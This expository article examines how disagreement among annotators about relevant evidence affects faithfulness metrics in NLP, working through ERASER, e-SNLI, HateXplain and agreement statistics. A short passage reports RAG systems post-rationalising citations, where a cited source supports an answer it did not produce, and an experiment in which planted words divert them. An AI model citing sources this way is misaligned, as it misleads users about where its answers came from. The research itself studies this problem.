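# Annotator Disagreement over Relevant Evidence and What It Means for Faithfulness Metrics

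## What it means for evidence to be relevant and for an explanation to be faithful

In natural language processing, a rationale is the part of an input that a person or program marks as evidence for a label. Researchers collect human rationales to train models and to check the explanations that models give. Annotators often agree on the label but mark different words as evidence for it. Many measures of an AI system's faithfulness rely on human rationales, or on similar human decisions about what counts as evidence, so this disagreement can affect conclusions about the system. How much it does depends on what "relevant" and "faithful" mean in a given measure, and researchers use both words in more than one sense.

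Three annotators, A, B and C, all label an invented 13-word film review as positive: "The plot is thin but the acting is superb and I left smiling". When a researcher asks them to mark the evidence, they choose different words, and none of them makes an obvious mistake. A marks only "superb", B marks "acting is superb", and C marks "superb", "left" and "smiling".

Suppose a model also labels the review positive. To get a rationale from the model, the researcher can use an attribution method, which scores each input word by how much it contributed to the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several families of these methods. Some delete or mask a word and record how the output changes. Others compute how sensitive the output is to small changes in the word's numerical representation, or fit a simple model that imitates the original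 near a single input. Shapley methods average a word's contribution over many combinations of the other words. The researcher can then keep only the highest-scoring words as the model's rationale and compare it with A's, B's or C's. The researcher may also replace the annotators with an LLM judge, a language model that labels outputs according to written instructions.

### Three questions about relevance

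A request for the relevant words can mean at least three things: the words that justify the label, the words that persuaded a particular annotator, or the words that the model's output depended on.

Philosophers draw a similar distinction about action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone in fact acts. In its example, a finance minister has a normative reason to introduce a tax on sugary drinks because the tax will reduce child obesity, but a corrupt minister might introduce it because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The entry also describes reasons that explain an action without favouring it or motivating anyone. It is mainly about reasons for acting, whereas labelling a review is closer to forming a belief, but it notes that reasons can arguably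 favour beliefs too.

In the review, "superb" and "left smiling" each justify the label. It is harder to know what persuaded C, who may have decided at "smiling" and then gone back to mark "superb" because it was the obvious word. The model may have responded to "I", if first-person reviews in its training data were mostly positive. In that case "I" explains the output but doesn't justify the label, so no sensible annotator would mark it.

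Even the question of justification has several right answers, because how much an annotator should mark depends on the instructions. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) compares the instructions that different projects gave their annotators. One project on film reviews asked for the most important words and phrases that would tell someone to see the film, while another asked for all words that reflect the sentiment. A's single word is a good answer to the first request but an incomplete answer to the second, because it leaves out "smiling".

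Neither wording requires annotators to report what persuaded them, and Tan doubts that people could do so reliably. Tan cites the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who found that people's reports of their own mental processes can be highly inaccurate. Tan also gives the example of admissions decisions, where people can use legitimate information to justify a preference based on race. Human rationales are therefore decent evidence of what justifies a label, weaker evidence of what persuaded the annotator, and no direct evidence of what led the model to its prediction.

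Annotators can also agree on a label for different reasons. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) examines natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one of its examples, three annotators all chose "contradiction", but their written explanations fell into different categories. Some drew an inference from background knowledge, while others pointed to something the text did not mention.

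The same person can also reach the same label for different reasons. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, had annotators judge a statement first against a caption and later against the photograph that the caption described. In 157 of the 850 pairs of explanations that they classified, the annotator kept the label but changed the rationale, which a dataset of labels alone would miss. This is not a general rate, because the 850 pairs came only from items where the pattern of disagreement had shifted between caption and photograph, and a photograph offers evidence that a caption lacks.

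### Faithful to a model, or to a source

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) gives two established meanings of "faithful". In work on text generation, an output is faithful if the input supports it. In work on reasoning, an explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the model's prediction. Calling the first "source support" and the second "faithfulness to the model" distinguishes them.

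*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the usual reference for faithfulness to the model, which it contrasts with plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to people. Someone who reads that the model called the review positive because of "superb" will probably find this plausible, but the explanation is unfaithful if the output depended on "I" instead. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a map of word scores as a claim about which parts of the input mattered more to the model, and that claim can be false. They also want faithfulness to be a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and a determined critic can find some input on which almost any method fails.

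*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if reading it helps someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. This is easier to test than a definition based on the model's internal process, because nobody has to look inside the model. But two models could behave alike for different internal reasons, and the same explanation would then count as equally faithful to both. That is a problem if the user wants to know how the model works, but not if they only want to predict its answers.

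Source support is a relation between a text and a document. If a system summarises the review as "The reviewer enjoyed the film despite its thin plot", the review supports the summary. It does not support "The reviewer saw the film twice", even if the reviewer did. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) uses "faithfulness" in this sense. It gives the example of a machine-written summary containing the phrase "Former London mayor", which used terms from the article but misrepresented what the article reported. That made the summary unfaithful to the document, regardless of how the model came to write the phrase.

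A text can have either property without the other, as citations show most clearly. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, studied systems that retrieve documents and then write an answer with references to them. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany. The system answers "Berlin" from what it learned in training, then cites a retrieved document that says so. The document supports the answer but did not produce it, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. In the reverse case, the system cites a document that did shape its answer but does not contain the statement. Wallat and colleagues would not call this second citation faithful either, because they formally define a "faithful citation" as requiring both support and causal influence, but keeping the two requirements separate makes it easier to see which one has failed.

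Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for the first kind of failure. They asked a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then copied four words of that answer onto the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon episode and asked again. The answer stayed the same, but the citation moved to the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still available. The citation followed the planted words in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a fourth set drawn from the web.

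The Wikipedia test measures how easily planted words divert a citation. This is related to the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful but is not the same quantity, so Khan and Bhuyan read slightly too much into the results when they sum them up as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven. The planted words also put part of the answer into the cartoon summary, so the model may have made some real use of it on the second run. The experiment does show that a citation can change while the answer stays the same, and a check of source support alone would not reveal why.

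### How far annotators agree

Researchers use measures of inter-annotator agreement to quantify how much A, B and C differ. The simplest is the share of words that two annotators label the same way. A and C both mark "superb" and leave the same ten words unmarked. They differ on "left" and "smiling", so they agree on 11 of 13 words, or 85%. This figure overstates their agreement because most words in any text are unmarked. *RedactionBench* (2026) points out that in the similar task of marking words to black out, even a random labeller could score well by leaving nearly every word unmarked.

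Cohen's kappa corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the standard formula:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations* (2026) calculates pₑ by multiplying the rates at which the two annotators use each possible label, then adding the products. A marks 1 of the 13 words and C marks 3. By chance, both would mark a word with probability 1/13 × 3/13, and both would leave it unmarked with probability 12/13 × 10/13. The sum is 123/169. Observed agreement is 11/13, or 143/169. Kappa is therefore (143 − 123) / (169 − 123) = 20/46, or 0.43.

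| Pair | Words treated alike | pₒ | pₑ | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 11 of 13 | 143/169 | 123/169 | 20/46 = 0.43 |
| A and C | 11 of 13 | 143/169 | 123/169 | 20/46 = 0.43 |
| B and C | 9 of 13 | 117/169 | 109/169 | 8/60 = 0.13 |

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. B and C chose the same label and both marked the strongest word in the review, but their kappa is barely above 0 because each also marked two words that the other did not.

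Kappa also depends on the text around the marks. If 87 neutral words that nobody marks are added to the review, the kappa for B and C rises from 0.13 to 0.31, even though neither has changed their view of what is evidence. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, warn that kappa values from different studies cannot be reliably compared, and the padded review illustrates one reason.

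Krippendorff's alpha instead compares observed disagreement, Dₒ, with the disagreement expected by chance, Dₑ, using the formula α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ. It accepts any number of annotators, missing answers, and ordered or numerical scales. A, B and C together make 39 decisions, 7 of them marks. Their observed disagreement is 8/39 and their expected disagreement is 448/1482, which gives an alpha of 9/28, or 0.32. When two annotators label every item, alpha and Cohen's kappa are close but not equal, although James writes that they are equivalent. For B and C alone, alpha is 0.17.

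### Where human judgment enters a metric

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgment has no place in evaluating faithfulness to the model. People cannot tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful, since if they already understood the model they would not need one. If every metric followed that advice, disagreement among annotators would trouble only measures of plausibility and source support. In practice human decisions can enter at five points:

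- The reference. Someone chooses whose marks a model's rationale has to match. A model that marks only "superb" matches A exactly and finds one of C's three words.
- The length of a rationale. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that give rationales, test faithfulness by removing a model's top-scoring words and watching its confidence. In one version of the test they set the number of words to the average length of the human rationales in the dataset. For the film review that average is 2.3 words, and it would be 1 if all the annotators worked like A.
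- The criterion. An LLM judge in *Averaging Bias* (2026) has instructions to accept a summary sentence only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it, and to reject the sentence when in doubt. A researcher who resolved doubt the other way could get higher scores for the same summaries. Tests without annotators involve choices too. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that common measures of faithfulness to the model can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, because they differ over what an explanation claims and which comparisons bear on it.
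- The aggregation. A majority vote on each word reduces the three rationales to "superb", while pooling every mark gives five words. The choice affects reported agreement as well. For several datasets DeYoung and colleagues compare each annotator with the majority, which would give an average kappa of 0.62 for A, B and C. Comparing the annotators with one another gives 0.33.
- The judge. Someone decides whether a person or a language model applies the criterion, and what would show that the model is good enough. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) adds the model to the pool of annotators and computes alpha for the mixed group, to see whether it agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. A model can pass that test easily when the people agree very little.

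## What datasets of human-marked evidence record

Reference rationales usually come from published datasets, so they depend on the instructions that the datasets' annotators followed. ERASER, a benchmark DeYoung and colleagues released in 2019, puts seven such datasets into a common format with a text, a label, and the parts of the text that support the label. DeYoung and colleagues adapted all seven from earlier projects, then hired people to add new marks to three of them. In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) reviewed 65 datasets of explanations and recorded who made the original marks. The lengths below are averages in tokens, which are roughly words and punctuation marks.

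| Dataset | Task | Length | Unit of marking | Annotators | Exhaustive, according to ERASER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Decide whether a clinical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome | 4,761 | Passages | Experts; medical professionals for the new marks | Only the new marks, on part of the data |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia article | 3,583 | Passages | Crowd workers for the new marks | Only the new marks, on part of the test set |
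| Movie Reviews | Decide whether a review is positive or negative | 774 | Words and phrases | An author of the dataset; two hired readers for the new marks | Only the new marks, on the test set |
| FEVER | Decide whether a source supports or refutes a claim | 327 | Sentences | Crowd workers | More or less |
| MultiRC | Decide whether an answer to a question about a text is right | 303 | Sentences | Crowd workers | More or less |
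| CoS-E | Choose among five answers to a commonsense question | 28 | Words and phrases | Crowd workers | More or less |
| e-SNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 16 | Words | Crowd workers | More or less |

Some of these marks were originally collected for purposes other than explaining a label. MultiRC had crowd workers mark sentences to check that each question needed more than one sentence to answer. ERASER (DeYoung et al.) attaches those sentences to every proposed answer, so the same marks serve as evidence that one answer is true and another is false. BoolQ paired each question with a Wikipedia passage that answered it. ERASER found that passage in the full article by approximate text matching and used all of it, about 110 tokens on average, as the rationale.

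### Rules that shape the marks

The e-SNLI dataset has the most detailed rules of the seven. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, hired 6,325 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker saw two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, along with the correct label. The worker highlighted the words that seemed essential for the label, then wrote an explanation using at least half of them. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a thesis that covers the same project, gives the fullest version of the highlighting rules:

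- For entailment, where the hypothesis follows from the premise, workers had to mark at least one word in the premise. The instructions encouraged them to mark words in the hypothesis too, but did not require it.
- For contradiction, they had to mark at least one word in each sentence.
- For neutral pairs, they had to mark at least one word in the hypothesis and could not mark any in the premise.

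Camburu and colleagues wanted the last rule to emphasise that the relation runs in one direction and to stop workers from confusing the two sentences. The rules also helped them filter out bad explanations. These reasons are sensible but have little to do with which words are evidence.

In one of their neutral pairs, for example, the premise describes a child laughing in a swing while a woman stands behind her, and the hypothesis is that a young mother is playing with her daughter. The written explanation is that "child" does not imply "daughter" and "woman" does not imply "mother", which depends on four words, but the worker could highlight only "daughter" and "mother". If a model's rationale is "woman" and "mother", "woman" will always count as an error.

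Camburu and colleagues also told workers to focus on the less obvious elements and skip the parts of the premise that the hypothesis repeats. In another of their examples, the premise that a man leans over a pickup truck entails the hypothesis that a man is touching a truck. The word "truck" matters, because the inference would fail if the hypothesis were about a boat, but workers following the instruction would focus on "leans over" and "touching".

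Some labels have no evidence that anyone could highlight. A neutral label depends on what the premise leaves out, and Wiegreffe and Marasović argue that only the written explanations in e-SNLI justify it. They make the same point about a dataset of personal attacks, in which a comment is labelled harmless because it contains no attack. ERASER drops the FEVER claims for which the source has too little information, while e-SNLI keeps its neutral pairs and collects marks for them. An average score over e-SNLI therefore includes many items whose reference rationale could not justify the label by itself.

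### Enough evidence and all the evidence

An annotator asked to justify a label can stop after finding enough evidence, but one asked to mark all the evidence must read to the end and decide about every borderline phrase. Wiegreffe and Marasović illustrate the difference with a reviewer who calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and then refuses to waste any more words on it. The first phrase is enough to justify a negative label, but an exhaustive rationale, which ERASER calls "comprehensive", also includes the second.

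Wiegreffe and Marasović found that annotators are typically asked for short, sufficient rationales rather than exhaustive ones. DeYoung and colleagues judged that the original marks in Movie Reviews and Evidence Inference were not necessarily exhaustive, so they paid for new, exhaustive ones. In the validation data, the share of text marked rose from 7.45% to 19.10% for Movie Reviews and from 1.38% to 4.47% for Evidence Inference. The documents and the annotators differ between the two rounds, so the instructions may not explain the whole increase. In Evidence Inference, the new annotators marked about five passages per question, compared with 1.3 in the original data, and the passages were slightly shorter. In Movie Reviews, the new annotators also marked more passages, but these were almost twice as long as the original ones.

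This kind of marking is slow. The medical professionals took an average of 31 minutes per article, at a cost of $13, and only one of them read each article. For BoolQ, DeYoung and colleagues offered crowd workers $1.50 per document, expecting the task to take much less than the 21 minutes it did. They describe the resulting rate, about $4.30 an hour, as unintended.

Researchers disagree about which of the older datasets are exhaustive. DeYoung and colleagues consider FEVER, MultiRC, CoS-E and e-SNLI exhaustive "more or less" by default. Wiegreffe and Marasović reject this for e-SNLI, and the annotation rules support them, because workers were not allowed to mark half of the evidence in a neutral pair. Camburu and colleagues also accepted explanations of neutral and contradictory pairs that gave only one of the reasons. For entailment, they were stricter and required workers to justify every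 part of the hypothesis that was not in the premise. But when they graded a sample of 1,000 explanations, entailment had the highest error rate, 19.55%, partly because workers gave only one argument to save effort.

It is harder to tell whether FEVER's annotators marked all the relevant evidence. Wiegreffe and Marasović cite another group of researchers who expected that they had not. Wiegreffe and Marasović conclude that nobody can reliably judge this afterwards from a general description of how a dataset was made, and they recommend that dataset makers publish their annotation instructions word for word.

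The meaning of recall and precision, two common scores, depends on whether the reference is exhaustive. Recall is the share of the reference's words that the model's rationale includes, and precision is the share of the rationale's words that are in the reference. Suppose a model marks "acting is superb" in the film review from the previous section, and an exhaustive rationale consists of the five words that A, B and C marked between them.

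| Reference | Words in the reference | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | superb | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| C | superb, left, smiling | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Exhaustive | acting, is, superb, left, smiling | 3/5 | 3/3 |

The model's recall is perfect against A, even though it missed "left" and "smiling". Its precision is poor against C, although every word it chose is evidence. DeYoung and colleagues acknowledge the problem with recall. They say it measures coverage of the evidence directly on the exhaustive data and only noisily elsewhere. Precision has a similar problem, because when the model chooses evidence that the annotator had no need to mark, that choice counts as a mistake.

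An annotator's marks can justify a label without being exhaustive. If a review says "great" twice, marking one occurrence is enough. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that the model may have used the other occurrence, which makes the faithfulness of such a short rationale hard to measure. They regard exhaustiveness as a convenience for measurement and warn against requiring it of every good explanation. But researchers who design a model to give exhaustive rationales need exhaustive human ones for comparison.

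### What ERASER's agreement figures measure

DeYoung and colleagues report how far annotators agreed on six of the seven datasets, and describe the agreement as substantial or better throughout.

| Dataset | Cohen's kappa | Annotators per document | Documents | Who was compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.618 ± 0.194 | 3 | 199 | Each crowd worker with the majority |
| CoS-E | 0.619 ± 0.308 | 2 | 100 | ERASER's team with the existing marks |
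| Movie Reviews | 0.712 ± 0.135 | 2 | 96 | Each hired reader with the majority |
| MultiRC | 0.728 ± 0.268 | 2 | 99 | ERASER's team with the existing marks |
| e-SNLI | 0.743 ± 0.162 | 3 | 9,807 | Each crowd worker with the majority |
| FEVER | 0.854 ± 0.196 | 2 | 24 | ERASER's team with the existing marks |
| Evidence Inference | none | 1 | none | No comparison |

DeYoung and colleagues expected high agreement on Evidence Inference because the annotators were medical experts, but they did not collect a second set of marks to check this.

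For BoolQ, Movie Reviews and e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority that included that annotator's own marks. In the film review, comparing annotators this way raises the mean kappa to 0.62, from 0.33 between pairs of annotators.

The gap arises because the majority vote removes every word that only one person marked. Comparing B with C counts both annotators' extra words as disagreement, while comparing B with the majority counts only B's. An annotator's own marks can also decide which words have a majority. If A had marked "acting" as well as "superb", both words would have a majority, and B's kappa with that majority would be 0.75, but B's kappa with the words that A and C both marked would still be only 0.43.

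Agreement with the majority is a reasonable measure of how well a reference represents the people who made it, but it doesn't show how closely a new annotator would match an earlier one, which a researcher needs to know before treating a model's mismatch with the reference as an error.

The problem is worse with two annotators, as in Movie Reviews, if a majority of two means that both must have marked the word. Each annotator has then marked everything in the reference, so recall is 1 whenever the two share at least one word. ERASER's table gives recall for Movie Reviews as 0.989 ± 0.102, which is almost exactly what would result from a recall of 1 on 95 documents and 0 on one more. The precision of 0.693 is more informative. On this reading, when one annotator marked a word, the other had marked it too about 69% of the time. Comparing annotators with a reference of this kind can also raise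 kappa considerably. B and C have a kappa of 0.13 with each other, but 0.43 with a reference containing only the one word they share.

The FEVER figure is the highest in the table and comes from the fewest documents, 24. If 0.196 is the standard deviation across documents, the mean has a margin of error of about ±0.08. FEVER's annotators also marked whole sentences. A typical document has 12 sentences, so two people who choose the same one agree on all of its roughly 30 tokens, including "the" and "of", whereas B and C had to agree word by word.

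### Later datasets and lower figures

Researchers still use ERASER's measures, increasingly with other data. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, write that evaluations of explainable hate speech detection commonly follow its framework. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports two of ERASER's overlap scores on English and Portuguese datasets outside the benchmark. *MFTCXplain* (2025) lists ERASER as pioneering work alongside newer rationale datasets in languages such as Vietnamese and Persian, and *X-MuTeST* (2026) adds word-level marks in Hindi, Telugu and English. ERASER's source datasets are also still in use. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) uses the e-SNLI highlights as its standard for what a plausible explanation should emphasise, though only for entailment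 and contradiction.

Much of the hate speech work relies on *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), a dataset of about 20,000 social media posts. Three crowd workers labeled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. Normal posts needed no marks, but if the majority chose hateful or offensive, two or three workers marked the words that could justify that label, about 5.5 words per post on average.

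The marks collected by Mathew and colleagues are evidence of what could justify a label, but may not reflect what persuaded the annotators. Mathew and colleagues describe them as the parts of the post on which the annotators based their decisions. However, they could not always return a post to the people who had labelled it, and workers had to justify the majority's label whatever they thought of the post themselves. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) still uses the marks as its reference, counting a word if any annotator marked it, whereas other projects require a majority.

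Agreement on these marks is lower than the agreement in ERASER. Muscato and colleagues give a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for the rationales in HateXplain. (The 0.46 in the original paper is for the labels.) They give 0.62 for HateBRXplain, in which two experts annotated 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. They also measure overlap, the number of words both annotators marked divided by the number either marked. The averages are apparently 0.35 for HateXplain and 0.67 for HateBRXplain, although the paper's sentence names HateBRXplain twice. A, B and C average 0.29 on the invented film review, so it is not an extreme case.

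The lowest figure, a mean kappa of 0.36 between pairs of annotators, comes from fact-checking. For *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2026) collected new marks for about 100 claims from Climate-Fever, a dataset that pairs claims about the climate with evidence from Wikipedia. Two students and one of the authors marked each token as supporting the claim, contradicting it or neither.

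Kappa was lower for climate claims than for the yes/no questions in BoolQ (0.618), but the two figures were computed differently, so they don't show that people agree less about climate claims. Brandl and Eberle compared annotators with one another, while DeYoung and colleagues compared them with a majority. In the film review, that choice alone changes kappa by 0.29, more than the 0.26 gap between the two datasets. Brandl and Eberle's annotators also had three options for each token, so two people could mark the same word as evidence for opposite conclusions. Finally, Brandl and Eberle joined all of an annotator's marks into one long sequence before computing kappa, while ERASER's figures appear to be averages over documents.

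The hate speech figures are also hard to compare with the others. Alpha does not measure agreement with a majority, which would inflate the score, so 0.49 is more comparable to Brandl and Eberle's 0.36 than to anything in ERASER's table. But the posts average only 23 tokens, and annotators mark a much larger share of each post than of a Wikipedia article, which affects the agreement expected by chance.

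A fair comparison would apply the same statistic to the individual annotators' marks in each dataset. This is possible for e-SNLI because Camburu and colleagues collected three sets of marks for every validation and test pair. Wiegreffe and Marasović note that for BoolQ and Movie Reviews, DeYoung and colleagues collected several exhaustive rationales per document but released only one, so the public data can't be used to calculate agreement between annotators.

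## Why annotators mark different evidence

Low agreement on rationales can mean that some annotators did the job badly, or that the text allows several good answers. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the usual term for the second possibility, "human label variation". It means plausible variation between annotators, which can arise because a text is ambiguous, an annotator is unsure, or more than one answer is correct. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the answers cannot all be correct.

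Plank divides researchers into two groups. One resolves variation between annotators, usually by taking a majority vote or discarding the items with the least agreement. The other keeps every annotator's answer and trains or evaluates models on all of them. Both groups can accept that annotators make mistakes. Plank counts lapses of attention as errors and considers distinguishing them from real variation an unsolved problem.

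The argument for variation was first made about labels, but it is easier to accept for rationales, because different rationales need not conflict the way positive and negative labels do. One annotator can mark "superb" and another "left smiling", and both phrases can be evidence that the review is positive.

Disagreement over evidence has at least six possible causes, and each needs a different test. The examples below use the invented review from the earlier sections: "The plot is thin but the acting is superb and I left smiling".

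| Cause | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | An annotator marks "The" because it comes first | Ask the same person again later, or ask whether they stand by their marks |
| Unclear instructions | A marks one word and B marks a phrase, because nobody told them which to do | Make the instructions precise and see whether the marks converge |
| Redundant evidence | One annotator stops at "superb" and another marks only "left smiling" | Show each of them the other's marks alone and ask whether they would be enough |
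| Different readings | One annotator takes "I left smiling" as praise, while another thinks the reviewer was glad to get out | Ask for a paraphrase, or remove the ambiguity and collect new marks |
| Different knowledge | An annotator who knows the film is a comedy marks "smiling", because it shows that the jokes worked | Give everyone the missing information |
| A different label | An annotator who thinks the review is negative marks "plot is thin" | Compare only annotators who chose the same label |

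We can rarely tell from the marks alone why annotators disagree. If one annotator marks "superb" and another marks "left smiling", the evidence may be redundant, or the annotators may have understood "important" differently.

### Careless workers and vague instructions

In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) tested the first two causes directly. They took 100 short film reviews from the sentiment dataset SST-2 and 100 questions from CoS-E, and had three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers mark the important words in each. They largely ruled out different labels and different readings by choosing items with clear answers and telling the workers what the answers were.

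Mechanical Turk records each worker's approval rate, the share of their past tasks that clients accepted. When Chiang and Lee hired workers with rates above 80%, about 17% of the annotations on CoS-E were empty, although the instructions warned that empty ones would earn nothing. With a 95% threshold, about 1.7% were empty. The 95% group also spent 52 seconds on each CoS-E question, compared with 22 seconds for the 80% group. But on SST-2 the 80% group was slower, at 71 seconds compared with 30, because it included both people who rushed and people who took more than a minute and a half.

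At every threshold, even the highest, Chiang and Lee found workers who marked only the first word, missed obvious evidence or chose words apparently at random. Some workers with Amazon's "Master" qualification did this consistently. For their next experiment, Chiang and Lee gave candidates ten similar tasks and chose the good workers by hand. They tried not to favour one style of marking, but this selection could still exclude people with unusual but defensible views of the evidence.

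They then gave the selected workers seven versions of the instructions. To see whether the wording affected the evaluation of models, they also scored five attribution methods against each set of marks. For each item, they took a method's top-scoring words, as many as the annotators had marked on average, and computed kappa between those words and the marks of whichever of the three annotators matched best. The table includes two methods that rely on how sensitive the output is to small changes in a word. Gradient measures this sensitivity at the real input, and Integrated Gradient adds it up along a path from a blank input to the real one.

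| What workers had to mark | Words marked, SST-2 | Words marked, CoS-E | Gradient, SST-2 | Integrated Gradient, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that support the answer | 36% | 32% | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Words critical for predicting the answer | 29% | 43% | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Parts that support the answer | 32% | 30% | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Parts critical for predicting the answer | 38% | 36% | 0.42 | 0.35 |
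| Words whose removal would lower their confidence in the answer | 21% | 20% | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Supporting parts, with short examples | 36% | 33% | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Supporting parts, with long examples | 45% | 38% | 0.41 | 0.34 |

On SST-2, workers shown long examples marked more than twice as much text as workers told to imagine removing each word. Small wording changes, such as "part" instead of "word", had no consistent effect. The removal instruction produced the highest agreement between workers on SST-2, while giving examples did not raise agreement.

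The wording changed which method scored highest. Integrated Gradient ranked first of the five under the removal instruction but fell behind Gradient when workers had seen long examples. Its score dropped almost steadily as the human marks got longer, while Gradient's hardly changed. Chiang and Lee give no margins of error, and each score is based on 100 reviews, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

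These results support the view that much disagreement is avoidable, with two qualifications. Most of the findings about agreement on SST-2 did not hold on CoS-E, where workers agreed well under most instructions. Chiang and Lee suggest this is because the CoS-E questions were shorter and people share common sense more than taste in films. The removal instruction can also produce agreement by leaving evidence out. Removing either "superb" or "I left smiling" from the invented review leaves the other to show that it is positive, so a worker who follows the instruction literally might mark neither.

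### Whether expertise removes disagreement

If careless or badly briefed crowd workers caused most of the disagreement, trained experts who helped write their own instructions should largely agree. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) studied two such experts in European human rights law, both of whom co-wrote the paper. One had worked as a case lawyer at the European Court of Human Rights, and the other was a visiting law professor who had been a trainee there.

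The experts practised on 10 cases and then annotated 40 more. In each case, someone claimed that a state had violated one or more articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, giving 76 case-article pairs. For each pair, the experts read the facts, predicted whether the Court would find a violation, and marked the text that supported their prediction. On average, the facts ran to 2,764 words, of which one expert marked 485 and the other 373.

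The two experts in Xu and colleagues' study had a mean kappa of only 0.24, with a range from −0.03 to 0.56. Brandl and Eberle found a higher kappa, 0.36, when two students and a researcher marked climate claims. The tasks differ too much to show that experts agree less than non-experts, and Xu and colleagues did not have non-experts mark the same cases. But their result shows that two experts can mark very different evidence even with shared guidelines. Models trained to predict the Court's decisions agreed with the experts even less, with kappas of about 0.09 to 0.12.

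Xu and colleagues combined earlier classifications of disagreement into a taxonomy with two main branches. The first covers the data:

- Genuine ambiguity. In law, the Convention's abstract wording often allows more than one argument for the same outcome.
- The way people produced the text. Court staff summarise the facts, and some summaries are repetitive or hard to follow.
- Missing context, such as instructions or background that the annotator needed.

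The second branch covers the annotator. It includes noise, such as sloppy work or a clumsy interface; subjectivity, which comes from people's opinions and experience; and change over time, because both a person's judgment and the law can shift.

To test parts of the taxonomy, they looked for measurable properties of the cases that should go with lower agreement.

| Property of the case or complaint | Mean kappa without it | Mean kappa with it | p-value |
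|---|---|---|---|
| The Court's database omits the complaint, usually because it is secondary | 0.278 | 0.086 | < 0.001 |
| The complaint concerns Article 6, on fair trials, which has many parts | 0.260 | 0.150 | 0.020 |
| The judges did not vote unanimously | 0.218 | 0.344 | 0.002 |
| The Court listed the case as especially significant | 0.242 | 0.249 | 0.856 |

The first two results fit the experts' comments. They had wanted to know which complaint was the main one and which part of Article 6 was at issue, but the task did not tell them. Xu and colleagues conclude that underspecified legal context was the main source of disagreement. That is probably too strong, since agreement was only 0.278 even on the complaints the database listed. Better information might have helped with the worst cases, but most of the disagreement would have remained. The p-values also treat the 76 pairs as independent,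 although many come from the same case.

The result for split votes was the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest the law had settled by the time the experts read the cases, but there was little time for that to happen, since the cases date from 2019 to 2022 and the paper from 2023.

The paper leaves unclear whether experts who predict different outcomes mark different evidence, because it gives conflicting descriptions of the groups it compares. Kappa was 0.341 in one group of expert pairs and 0.225 in the other. The paper defines the higher-scoring group as pairs with matching predictions, but later discusses it as pairs with different predictions. If the later description is correct, the experts often relied on the same facts and drew opposite conclusions, which is what they told the researchers.

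Redundant evidence probably played a part too. Under the guidelines, the experts were to mark one mention of a repeated event if a single event was enough for the legal assessment, but every mention if the repetition itself mattered. For example, the number of times a court postponed an investigation may show unreasonable delay. Two experts could agree on the facts and still mark very different amounts of text if only one of them thought the repetition mattered. Agreement was somewhat lower for cases with more paragraphs (r = −0.27), which is consistent with this explanation, although longer texts also give experts more chances to differ for any reason.

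Annotators can disagree because they know different amounts about a topic, since an expert may see an argument that a less informed reader would miss. People judging summaries can also disagree when only some of them use outside knowledge.

### Different readings and different reasons

Written explanations can show how an annotator read a text, which marks alone usually cannot. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) collected such explanations for natural language inference in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*. They had 48 native English speakers choose their own labels, highlight the relevant words and explain each choice, whereas the workers for e-SNLI had explained labels they were given. The resulting dataset, LiveNLI, has 1,415 explanations for 122 sentence pairs, with at least 10 for each pair.

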